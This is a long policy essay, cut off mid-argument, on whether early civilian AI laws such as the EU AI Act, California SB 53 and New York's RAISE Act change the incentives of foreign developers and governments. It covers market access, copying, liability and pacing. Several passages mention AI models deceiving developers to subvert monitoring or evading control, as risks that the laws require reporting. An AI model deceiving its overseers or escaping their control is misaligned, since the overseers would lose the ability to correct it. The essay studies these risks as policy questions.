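# Whether civilian AI regulation shapes the incentives that later countries and companies face when developing AI

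## What the question asks, and which rules exist

Civilian AI regulation consists of binding rules on companies and other non-military bodies that develop or deploy artificial intelligence. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such rules for frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One argument for these rules is that they could reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A model that posed such a risk could come from any country with enough money and chips, so a rule in one place does limited good unless it also affects what people do elsewhere. People disagree about whether it does, and in which direction.

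Suppose California alone forbade its companies to train models above a certain size until they had passed a safety test. A Californian company could comply or move. A company in Texas would still have to decide whether to build such a model, and a company abroad with less money would have to decide whether to copy one. Other governments could adopt the same test, a weaker one or none, and some might invite Californian companies to relocate. The question is how much California's rule would change each of these decisions.

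An incentive here is the difference in expected payoff between two courses of action. The expected payoff of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, the test costs the Californian company $100 million and moving would cost it $500 million, so its incentive to move is minus $400 million and it stays. If the test also delays the model by six months, and there is a 40 percent chance that an untested rival uses the delay to take $3 billion of the company's profit, staying carries a further expected loss of $1.2 billion and the incentive to move becomes plus $800 million. If the rival has to pass the same test, that loss disappears and the company stays. Much of the dispute is about whether an early rule makes others more likely to follow, and so whether rivals will face the same test. A government's payoffs (tax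 revenue, military strength, votes, the safety of its citizens) are harder to price, but the comparison has the same form.

### Training, compute and copying

The AI models at issue are programs whose outputs depend partly on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights through training, which means running an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) divides training into pretraining, in which the model learns from nearly the whole internet to predict the next fragment of text, and post-training, in which the developer refines the model's behaviour.

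Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. California and New York apply their laws above a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counted over the model's whole training. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 30,000 such chips running continuously would take a little under six weeks. In practice, the threshold limits the laws to companies that can afford about that many chips.

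Training compute is convenient for legislators because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is a poor one. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding in 2024 but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this type also do better when they spend more compute on answering each question, which a measure of training compute doesn't include. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the law on the developer's size, measured for instance by its yearly research spending. California and New York combine the two approaches. Their laws cover developers based on their models' compute, and impose the heaviest duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

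Deployment means making a model available to others. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current wording of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, excludes access granted by a developer mainly so that an outsider can help build or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a finished model heavily in-house, for instance to write the code for its successor, without deploying it.

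In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and obtains similar capabilities at a fraction of the cost. This makes it cheaper for the company abroad in the example above to follow a competitor. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records that an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models once the compute behind them cost more than $5 million, but the legislature later deleted the reference. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggests that the clause was a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model appeared in January 2025. It also suggests that the legislature removed the clause because small, powerful models might come from other techniques and escape a rule that named only distillation. A distilled model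 that takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train now falls outside the Act, however capable it is.

### Which AI, which activity, and when the law acts

Civilian and military AI can use the same chips and even the same weights, but the law distinguishes them by who develops them. The RAISE Act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group, so it binds a company that trains a model above the threshold but not a defence department that trains an identical one. Regulation can therefore lower the danger from companies without changing the danger from armed forces.

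Rules on development govern how a model is made, and rules on use govern what people do with it. New York's RAISE Act regulates development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on somebody else's model are not frontier developers under the act. New York also regulates use. In October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that restricts manipulative or sycophantic chatbot responses to minors, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

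Whether a rule covers the use or the development of AI affects companies' incentives. A chatbot company cannot avoid the October law by training its model in another country, because the law applies based on where the customer is. A rule on development encourages companies to train elsewhere if it applies only where the training happens. New York's rule also covers models that companies deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a company is therefore not automatically exempt because its headquarters are elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on use to burden development too, since customers who face high compliance costs buy less AI.

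Preventive regulation applies before harm occurs, through testing, audits, licensing or limits on training. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards. Illinois SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers, is preventive. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, relies on liability. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would create grounds for holding the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking incidents. The two categories overlap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that liability compensates victims but also prevents harm, since a company that fears a lawsuit takes more care.

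### Why liability runs out at the extreme

That preventive effect depends on the company expecting to pay. Its expected bill for an accident is the probability of the accident, times the probability that a court finds against it, times the amount the court can collect. Suppose the court always finds against the company, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that destroys $1 billion of property. The expected bill is $1 million, so the company has reason to spend up to that much on removing the risk. If the accident would instead destroy $1 trillion of property and the company is worth $100 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the expected bill is only $100 million because the court can't collect more than the company has. The deterrent therefore stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value. If the accident caused human extinction, there would be no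 plaintiff and no court, so the expected bill would be zero and the company would have no deterrent.

Company owners would also die in an extinction event, so they have a reason to be careful even without a law. But they would weigh only their own lives against their own gains, and ignore the lives of everyone else. Curl and Rozenshtein do not discuss extinction in these terms, but their general rule also favors prevention here, since they hold that prevention is worth more when harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy. They also warn that a preventive rule has to predict the harm, and may easily forbid too much when a technology has so many applications. They expect a workable regime to need both preventive rules and remedies after the fact.

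Liability still has advocates. Curl and Rozenshtein cite Gabriel Weil, who considers it the most suitable tool for regulating AI, but also Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who stress its limits and prefer stronger transparency requirements. Courts might address the risk of extinction indirectly, by making a company that causes a survivable accident pay damages that reflect how much worse it could have been. That works only if survivable accidents come first. The argument from extinction therefore shows that liability is not enough on its own, but it leaves open how much preventive regulation to add and what kind.

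### The rules as of December 2026

Four laws impose preventive duties on frontier developers, and two are already in force. The entries for the American states are based on accounts from November 2026. The EU entry is based on a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026, and the law's starting date comes from the AI Act itself.

| Law | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Providers of models from 10^23 operations, with heavier duties from 10^25 or by official designation | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; in the heavier tier also model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
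| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | A public safety framework, transparency reports, whistleblower protection, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The same compute and revenue thresholds as California | A public safety framework, transparency reports, registration with the state, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
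| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models and their outside evaluators | Duties similar to California's, with independent audits of compliance |
| United States, federal | No statute | None | None |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states' laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's law defines it as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. CSIS notes that the European Union also includes wider social harms,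 such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

New York's Act shows what such a law requires of a company. A large developer must write a framework that states how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if one has them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must publish the framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. Before or at each deployment, it must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments, and every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must also report certain incidents, including a model deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. If an incident threatens imminent death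 or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of the four laws caps the size of a model or makes a company seek permission before it starts training. The American laws mostly require a developer to state how it will handle catastrophic risk and then do what it said, and they let the developer set its own danger thresholds. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". The hypothetical Californian test at the start of this section is far stricter than any existing law. Experience with the existing laws is therefore good evidence of how companies and governments respond to disclosure rules that are easy to follow, but weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that delayed development by months.

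The laws also bind very few companies. CSIS reports that in May 2026, estimates by the research group Epoch AI put three notable models above 10^26 training operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's heavier duties would cover all of these models. The count above 10^26 is probably too low, since New York's registration requirement extends to Anthropic, which made none of the three.

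In the last months of 2026, the activity was mostly in New York. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to their models before release, but CSIS stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. Two pending bills would go much further than the states have. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic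 risk. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to oversee it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. She had published a summary of the changes by the end of that month, but not the full text.

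## The case that early domestic rules set the terms for those who come later

The laws now in force bind a handful of companies and require fairly little of them. People who want stricter laws soon, before other countries have agreed to anything, have to explain why those laws would change the behavior of developers and governments they don't bind. They offer several explanations, each based on a different group's incentives. A foreign company may want customers in the regulated market. A legislator elsewhere may need a text to copy, and a regulated company may want its rivals bound too. Later regulators may find much of the work already done, and a rival government may be more willing to restrain its own developers.

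### Access to a large market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of the European Union's rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies choose to apply the rules everywhere, and de jure when other governments copy them. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the draft EU AI Act. In their account, a multinational company facing a strict new rule must decide whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for other countries. The de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant product elsewhere too.

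They adapt Bradford's theory into five conditions that make this outcome more likely:

1. The market is large, and multinational companies serve it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at no less than 15 percent of the world market for AI, based on estimates that run from 15 percent (its share of world GDP) to 22 percent (its share of the software market). They contrast chemicals, where global companies carried EU rules abroad, with metals, where most producers sell regionally and the rules stayed at home.
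2. The rule is stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point. Otherwise it changes nothing abroad.
3. The regulator has the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish violations. Confusing rules cost more to follow, and without enforcement companies could ignore them even inside the EU.
4. Demand and supply are inelastic, which means that buyers and sellers don't react much when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality. Inside the EU, this keeps the market worth serving. Outside it, companies can sell the compliant version without losing many customers.
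5. Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition amounts to an inequality. Once a company has decided to serve the EU, it sells one version everywhere if

R_c − V_c > R_n − V_n − F − D

These terms all cover the company's business outside the EU. R_c and R_n are its revenue from the compliant and non-compliant versions, and V_c and V_n are the compliance costs that grow with each version's sales. D is the cost of building and maintaining a second version, and F is the one-off cost of making it meet other countries' rules. Neither side includes the one-off cost of complying with the EU's rule, because the company has already paid it.

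A hypothetical American developer earns $1 billion a year, $150 million of it in the EU. Complying with a new EU rule costs $50 million a year. Selling the compliant version in the rest of the world would cost another $50 million, partly for extra staff and partly in lost sales to customers who prefer a less restricted competitor. Other countries have no rules, so F and V_n are zero. The table shows the developer's yearly earnings, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions about the rule.

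| Choice | A second version costs $5m | A second version costs $80m | A second version costs $80m, and EU compliance costs $110m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Keep two versions | 945 | 870 | 810 |
| Sell one compliant version | 900 | 900 | 840 |

In the first case, the developer makes a separate version for Europe, and customers elsewhere notice no difference. In the second, it sells the compliant version everywhere, so a European rule determines what people in Brazil or India can buy. The developer switches from the first approach to the second when making a separate version would cost more than $50 million, which is what it costs to sell the compliant version abroad. In the third case, complying costs so much that the developer stops selling in Europe. A regulator that wants to influence companies abroad therefore has to keep the cost of complying below what its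 market is worth to them.

Real compliance costs may leave more room than this for selling a single version. The European Commission estimated that the draft Act would add at most 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a "high-risk" system, though an earlier study for the Commission estimated up to 17 percent. Compliance can also attract customers. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's product-safety mark as a sign of quality. If foreign buyers felt the same about AI, R_c could exceed R_n, and the developer would have a reason to sell one version even if a second were cheap.

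Siegmann and Anderljung expected the de facto effect for medical devices, software that manages workers, and some foundation models (large general models that other companies build products on). They thought it unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, where suppliers tend to be local. They thought it less likely to reach China, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly sell at home, and those that sell abroad tend to already have separate products for those markets.

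### Why a rule on training is harder to confine

The cost of a second version depends on how early in production it has to diverge from the first. A developer designs a model, gathers data, trains the model, adjusts it for particular uses, tests it and builds an interface for it. If a rule affects only the interface, a second version is almost free. For example, the draft AI Act required chatbots to identify themselves, and a company could comply by showing a notice only to users with European internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung give a similar example from the car industry. To comply with a 2018 revision of European rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

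A rule about training data, or about how reliably a model must handle unfamiliar situations, may require changes much earlier in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. The developer might have to train a second model from scratch, which at the 10^26 threshold would occupy the 30,000 chips of the earlier example for another six weeks. It would then have two models to test, secure and update. Developers of large models benefit from paying for training once and then serving each extra customer cheaply, and a second training run reduces that benefit.

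A cap on training would be even harder to confine to one country. Suppose a country opened its market only to developers that trained no model above a certain size anywhere in the world. A developer could not follow this rule for that country's customers and ignore it for everyone else, because training a larger model for any market would break the rule. No current law sets such a condition.

However, some rules on training are easy to confine to one market. The developer may be able to comply by fine-tuning a finished model, which means giving it a short round of extra training, or by filtering its outputs for that market. A compulsory safety test before release is also easy to confine, since the developer can launch elsewhere first and enter the regulated market after the test. Developers can also escape some rules by moving. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that research would leave the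 EU if the Act applied directly to research and development, whether or not a product reached the market.

### Copying and lobbying

An early law gives later legislatures an incentive to copy it, because copying saves much of the drafting work and companies that already comply with the original have less reason to resist a copy. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish learning, in which a government copies a rule after seeing it succeed, from imitation, in which it copies before there are any results. They think copying is more likely if other governments already worry about the same problem, if the first law has no competitors, and if its drafters promote it abroad.

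Most countries that copy a rule meant to reduce existential risk would have to do so without evidence that it worked, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that a rule prevented. Their legislatures could still learn how much compliance cost in the first country and whether companies left. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that similar laws do not prove copying, because two governments may independently reach the same answer to the same problem.

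Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules on AI to spread most easily to smaller trading partners, to reach China in some areas, and to reach American federal law mainly through the states. A government can also copy selectively. China's 2021 law on personal data protects citizens against companies much as the EU's law does, but it leaves the government free, and they expected the same division for AI. If they are right, a Chinese copy of a Western AI law might restrain Chinese companies but not the Chinese government.

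Regulated companies can also spread a rule by lobbying for it in other countries. Suppose the developer in the table sells one compliant version everywhere, and its main American competitor has no customers in Europe. Complying outside the EU costs the developer $50 million a year, which the competitor doesn't pay. An American law with the same requirements would cost the developer almost nothing extra and would remove the competitor's advantage, so the developer has a reason to lobby for one. Siegmann and Anderljung think such lobbying is more likely in an industry with a few large companies, because they can coordinate more easily. After the EU introduced its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the heads of Alphabet and Apple and a senior Microsoft executive called for similar American legislation.

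But public statements are easy to make, and there is little evidence from the EU that this lobbying changes laws. Siegmann and Anderljung found one clear case, an environmental management scheme that European companies helped turn into an international standard in 1996. They found more cases that began in American states, including rules on car emissions. They predicted that companies would oppose a strict state AI law, lose, and then ask Congress to impose something similar on everyone.

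Companies can also get equal terms by getting the stricter law removed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) quotes what companies told the US government in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI Action Plan. Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models (federal preemption). OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state rules and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. A strict state law gives companies a reason to lobby Congress, but they may lobby for a weaker rule.

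### Institutions and reciprocity

The first regulator has to develop tests of what models can do, train auditors, and decide which company secrets they may see. In its August 2026 blog post *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies, treats this as a reason to start early. It uses "pacing" to mean deliberately delaying the development of AI above a given capability. The group's members disagree about whether the United States should slow its developers sharply now, but they all support an immediate trial of moderate pacing so that officials and companies learn how to do it. The post also argues that early pacing would set a precedent for later limits.

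The preparations it recommends include government measurements of companies' unreleased models and agreements on which auditors would have access to what. A later Congress could then regulate faster and at lower cost, though a foreign government or an international body would benefit less. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, would be enough for a purely American rule. An agreement with China would need monitoring hardware that still requires development, because the Chinese government can physically tamper with its own data centres.

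Governments can also reward each other's restraint directly, for example by offering better market access to countries with similar rules. Under the GDPR, the EU makes it easier to transfer personal data to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, and Japan obtained this status after strengthening its law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a similar arrangement was unlikely for the AI Act.

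The AI Futures Project suggests a way for the United States to reward Chinese restraint with its own. The US government would limit the risk that American companies may create, starting at a level it could achieve if other countries did not regulate adequately. It could then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up.

An American offer to slow down if China shows restraint, and to speed up if China races, would affect a Chinese official deciding whether to restrain a Chinese developer. Restraint would make that developer safer but, without the offer, would also set China back relative to the United States. Under the offer, American companies would slow down too, so China would fall back less and face less danger from their models. Racing would also become less attractive, because the Americans would respond by speeding up. All this requires the official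 to believe the offer, to be able to check what American companies are doing, and to worry about losing control of AI. Without that worry, he would see little benefit in making AI safer.

### Slowing China by slowing the United States

The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would slow Chinese developers even if Beijing did not cooperate. It says much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and from algorithms that American companies discovered. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable ones to steal.

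The group estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If China would otherwise reach today's American level in four to eight months, an American halt would delay it by another four to eight months. The post gives no calculation for the one-year estimate, on which much of the argument depends. If Chinese companies could make the same progress almost as quickly without American help, a halt would end the American lead and slow China very little.

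The risk of theft strengthens the argument for pacing. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep out another state's spies, so in a faster race China could steal each new American model soon after it was finished. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead when the most dangerous capabilities arrived. Slowing down without better security would not have this effect, because China could still steal the models, although they would be weaker.

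Distillation and theft affect what Chinese developers can do, but pacing could leave them just as eager to compete, or more so. A company with nothing better to copy has more reason to pay for original research, and overtaking the leader looks easier when the leader has stopped. The group itself thinks American pacing without China could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. It believes using that year well would substantially reduce the risk, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. During that year, China might also follow the American example or become more willing to negotiate, and experience with domestic pacing would help both countries run a joint system.

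### Abiri's objections to deregulating for speed

Many politicians and companies think any such delay is dangerous. Abiri calls their position the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race and regulate once it has won. He finds versions of it in both Washington and Beijing. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept their security assessments and censorship but dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft. Abiri argues that when each country races for an advantage, all of them become less safe, which he calls mutually assured deregulation.

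Abiri's argument suggests another way an early rule could influence others. Officials who justify deregulation by pointing to an unrestrained rival would have a weaker case if that rival visibly restrained its developers. His main concern, however, is whether deregulation benefits the country that deregulates. He says it does only if three assumptions hold, and he disputes all three.

Abiri argues that a period of unregulated speed would not produce a durable lead, because leads in AI disappear within months. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new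 employers. But two chatbots can please users about equally and still differ a great deal on harder work. Abiri also accepts that even a one-year lead could justify the sacrifices of going unregulated if it brought a decisive strategic benefit, though he doubts it would.

The next assumption, which Abiri calls "low drag", is that safety rules slow developers enough that removing them brings a real gain in speed. He answers that well-designed rules often help companies. Businesses in a test programme run by Britain's financial regulator got authorisation 40 percent faster than through the regulator's usual procedure. After Congress reformed the US Food and Drug Administration's review process, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Both examples show that a well-run regulatory procedure is faster than a poorly run one, but an AI developer in most of the United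 States is comparing a new procedure with none.

Abiri cites a review of 58 studies for the claim that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. He also concedes that bad rules are costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. This evidence makes a reasonable case that audits and disclosure need not cripple a developer, but it can't support a pacing rule, because the purpose of such a rule is to slow developers down.

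The last assumption is that a country gains more safety from reaching the frontier first than it loses by developing AI hastily. Abiri thinks it loses more. He expects unregulated AI to help adversaries with cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, and later to help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, a race could lead a country to deploy artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work) that nobody could control or recall.

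Abiri also answers three arguments for racing to AGI. The first is that democracies must get there first so that the technology reflects their values. He replies that without strong safeguards, less scrupulous governments would soon obtain and modify whatever the democracies had built. The second is that safety researchers need the newest models. Abiri says that researchers already have full access to current models and still struggle to correct deception and other failures, and that rules can allow research while requiring tests and a staged release. The third is that a leader's capability advances build on one another, while its safety discoveries help everyone, including its rivals. Abiri disputes this by pointing to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, where he believes early rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them.

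His point about fading leads makes racing look less rewarding, but it doesn't necessarily favour restraint. Slowing the leader slows everyone if capabilities spread because followers copy the leader, as the AI Futures Project believes, but it slows only the leader if followers can advance on their own. Abiri presents DeepSeek as an example of independent ingenuity, since it matched a leading OpenAI model despite being forced by American export rules to use less advanced chips. The more of China's progress comes from work of this kind, the less an American limit would slow China.

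### What has to be true

The case for going first depends on these premises:

- Foreign developers want customers in the regulated market more than they want to avoid the rule, and they cannot cheaply comply for that market alone.
- The first rule is affordable and enforceable enough that other governments want to copy it.
- Regulated companies try to bind their competitors, and do not succeed in getting the original rule weakened.
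- Developers who are behind depend on the leader's models and discoveries.
- Rival governments also fear losing control of AI, can see the first country's restraint, and expect it to last if they reciprocate.

Some of these could fail without ruining the rest. For instance, an American limit might slow Chinese developers by leaving them less to copy, even if no government imitated the law. But partial success is less useful for a limit on dangerous AI than for an ordinary safety rule. A rule on car brakes that reaches half the world's manufacturers prevents many of the accidents, whereas any frontier developer that an AI limit doesn't reach could still cause the catastrophe. The developers most likely to escape the limit are those that sell only at home or work for a state.

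Early rules also have to influence other countries soon enough to matter. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later, in August 2025. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can fully automate software engineering, the point by which they all want aggressive pacing to begin. If they are roughly right, a government that waits to see how a foreign law works before copying it may well act too late. Influence on other countries would then have to come mostly from direct bargaining between governments and from the slowdown that followers suffer when they have less to copy.

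## The case that domestic rules do not bind others, do harm, or come in the wrong order

Critics of early domestic rules include people who take existential risk seriously, and their objections differ. Some expect the rules to leave everyone in more danger. Others welcome the rules but think only a limit on every country could prevent a catastrophe. Still others want governments to hire experts and gather information before restricting anything.

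### How a rule could increase the danger

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes four ways heavy regulation might backfire, each as a short story about a country that has regulated AI. The essay says more than one of these patterns will probably appear if heavy regulation passes, though it doesn't present the stories as forecasts, and some of them contradict each other.

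One essay argues that lawmakers will almost certainly choose the wrong safety tasks for AI companies, because safety researchers themselves disagree about what safety requires. In the essay's story, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the official tests miss. Her manager tells her to work on its face recognition instead, because the model is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos, and the regulator won't approve it until the company fixes this. Congress wrote the rules before anyone invented the technique that worries her. If a law occupied six of a real company's ten safety researchers, it would reduce the danger only if compliance achieved more than those six would have achieved otherwise, or if the company hired replacements.

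In another story, a small group asks the regulator for computing time to study how models work internally. The regulator refuses but approves large requests from leading AI companies and from military contractors, whose applications fit its forms. A coalition with conflicting aims created the agency, so its staff follow procedures that don't form a plan for reducing extinction risk.

In the scenario most relevant to other countries, a frightening film prompts the United States to close its AI companies and ban links between more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers move to India and Australia, which Washington can't pressure because it needs both as partners against China. New technologies appear in the countries that kept working on AI, so the United States loses influence and becomes less able to persuade others to stop. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was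 before the ban, but most of the work now happens in countries that care less about safety. In this scenario, a strict rule gives other countries more reason to continue, because they gain some of the regulator's researchers and its chance to lead.

In the remaining story, a law forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence. This ends the free publication of powerful models' weights, and everyone has to rent access from a few companies, which eventually produce most of the country's goods and dictate government policy. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly warns that if AI became powerful enough to threaten humanity, rules on the models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. A supporter of licensing might answer that a government can supervise three companies more easily than three hundred, and that each would have fewer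 rivals to race against. That answer depends on the regulator being independent of the three companies.

That independence may be hard to preserve. In regulatory capture, an industry comes to dominate the agency or legislature that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in AI than in most industries, because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Other groups can capture a regulator too. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), expects a central AI regulator to attract every lobby with a grievance. For instance, a profession that fears competition could ask for a rule requiring one of its licensed members to review any AI output in its field.

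### Governments' own incentives

Even a well-drafted rule needs a government that wants to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts that governments do, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so officials gain little by preventing it. Tabarrok sees the same pattern in public debt and climate change. Officials gain much more by arming against rivals and protecting organised groups at home. For example, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant its effect on jobs.

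Tabarrok's main precedent is nuclear technology. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power until the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build weapons. He expects governments to slow AI companies in the same way while continuing to develop military and surveillance systems, which would advance the most dangerous uses relative to the rest. New York's RAISE Act would not prevent this, since it binds only nongovernmental developers.

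Tabarrok also doubts that successful lobbying would produce a law that did what its supporters wanted. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He says the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, and so obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He thinks AI safety advocates should not expect to do much better, especially since many of them propose similar permits for AI models.

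One commenter on the essay replied that companies care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that markets make owners care about the future. A farmer about to retire doesn't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm. The price of an AI company should likewise fall if investors think it might destroy itself. But the price reflects only the investors' own loss, so, as with liability, the owners could still accept a risk that was bad for everyone else.

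Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, gave a more general reply. He agreed that regulation often misfires and said he took regulatory capture seriously enough to doubt his own work. But he compared regulating AGI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. He wanted only some kinds of regulation. At minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to justify in writing their claims about those systems' goals and constraints.

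Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, rejected this reasoning. He argued that people who expect disaster should avoid drastic measures, because humanity's best chance is that they are wrong, and if they are, the measures themselves could do the damage. He feared that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people might lead to totalitarianism or move the most dangerous work from companies to less competent governments.

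In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett pointed out that about 0.7 percent of people die each year, and that advanced AI might save many of them. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a one-year pause is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might achieve this but was sceptical of the explanations he had heard. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause just as AGI arrived would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points. But in the story about the American ban, one to four years of delay achieve nothing, because researchers spend that time studying systems too weak to be informative about the dangerous ones. A delay is therefore worth much more if it comes when researchers already have models close to the dangerous level.

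Most of these objections concern licences, compute rationing and outright bans, and are much weaker against Kokotajlo's reporting duties or the four laws already enacted. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, is puzzled that writers who accept the need for targeted rules against AI disasters so often oppose the bills that contain them. But light rules avoid these harms partly because they change so little. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need some of the powers that the stories warn about. Weak rules can also backfire, according to a formal model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025).

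### Regulating use but not development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that governments can regulate how people in their own countries use AI, for example in hiring, lending or medicine. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, objects only to restraining the development of more capable models.

Koonin thinks nobody could verify such restraint internationally. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count uranium. Biological weapons are easier to hide, but DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences, and a government planning an attack might reveal it by vaccinating its own people first. Koonin argues that AI development leaves no comparable traces. In his example, someone trains a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers, and from the outside the work looks like weather forecasting.

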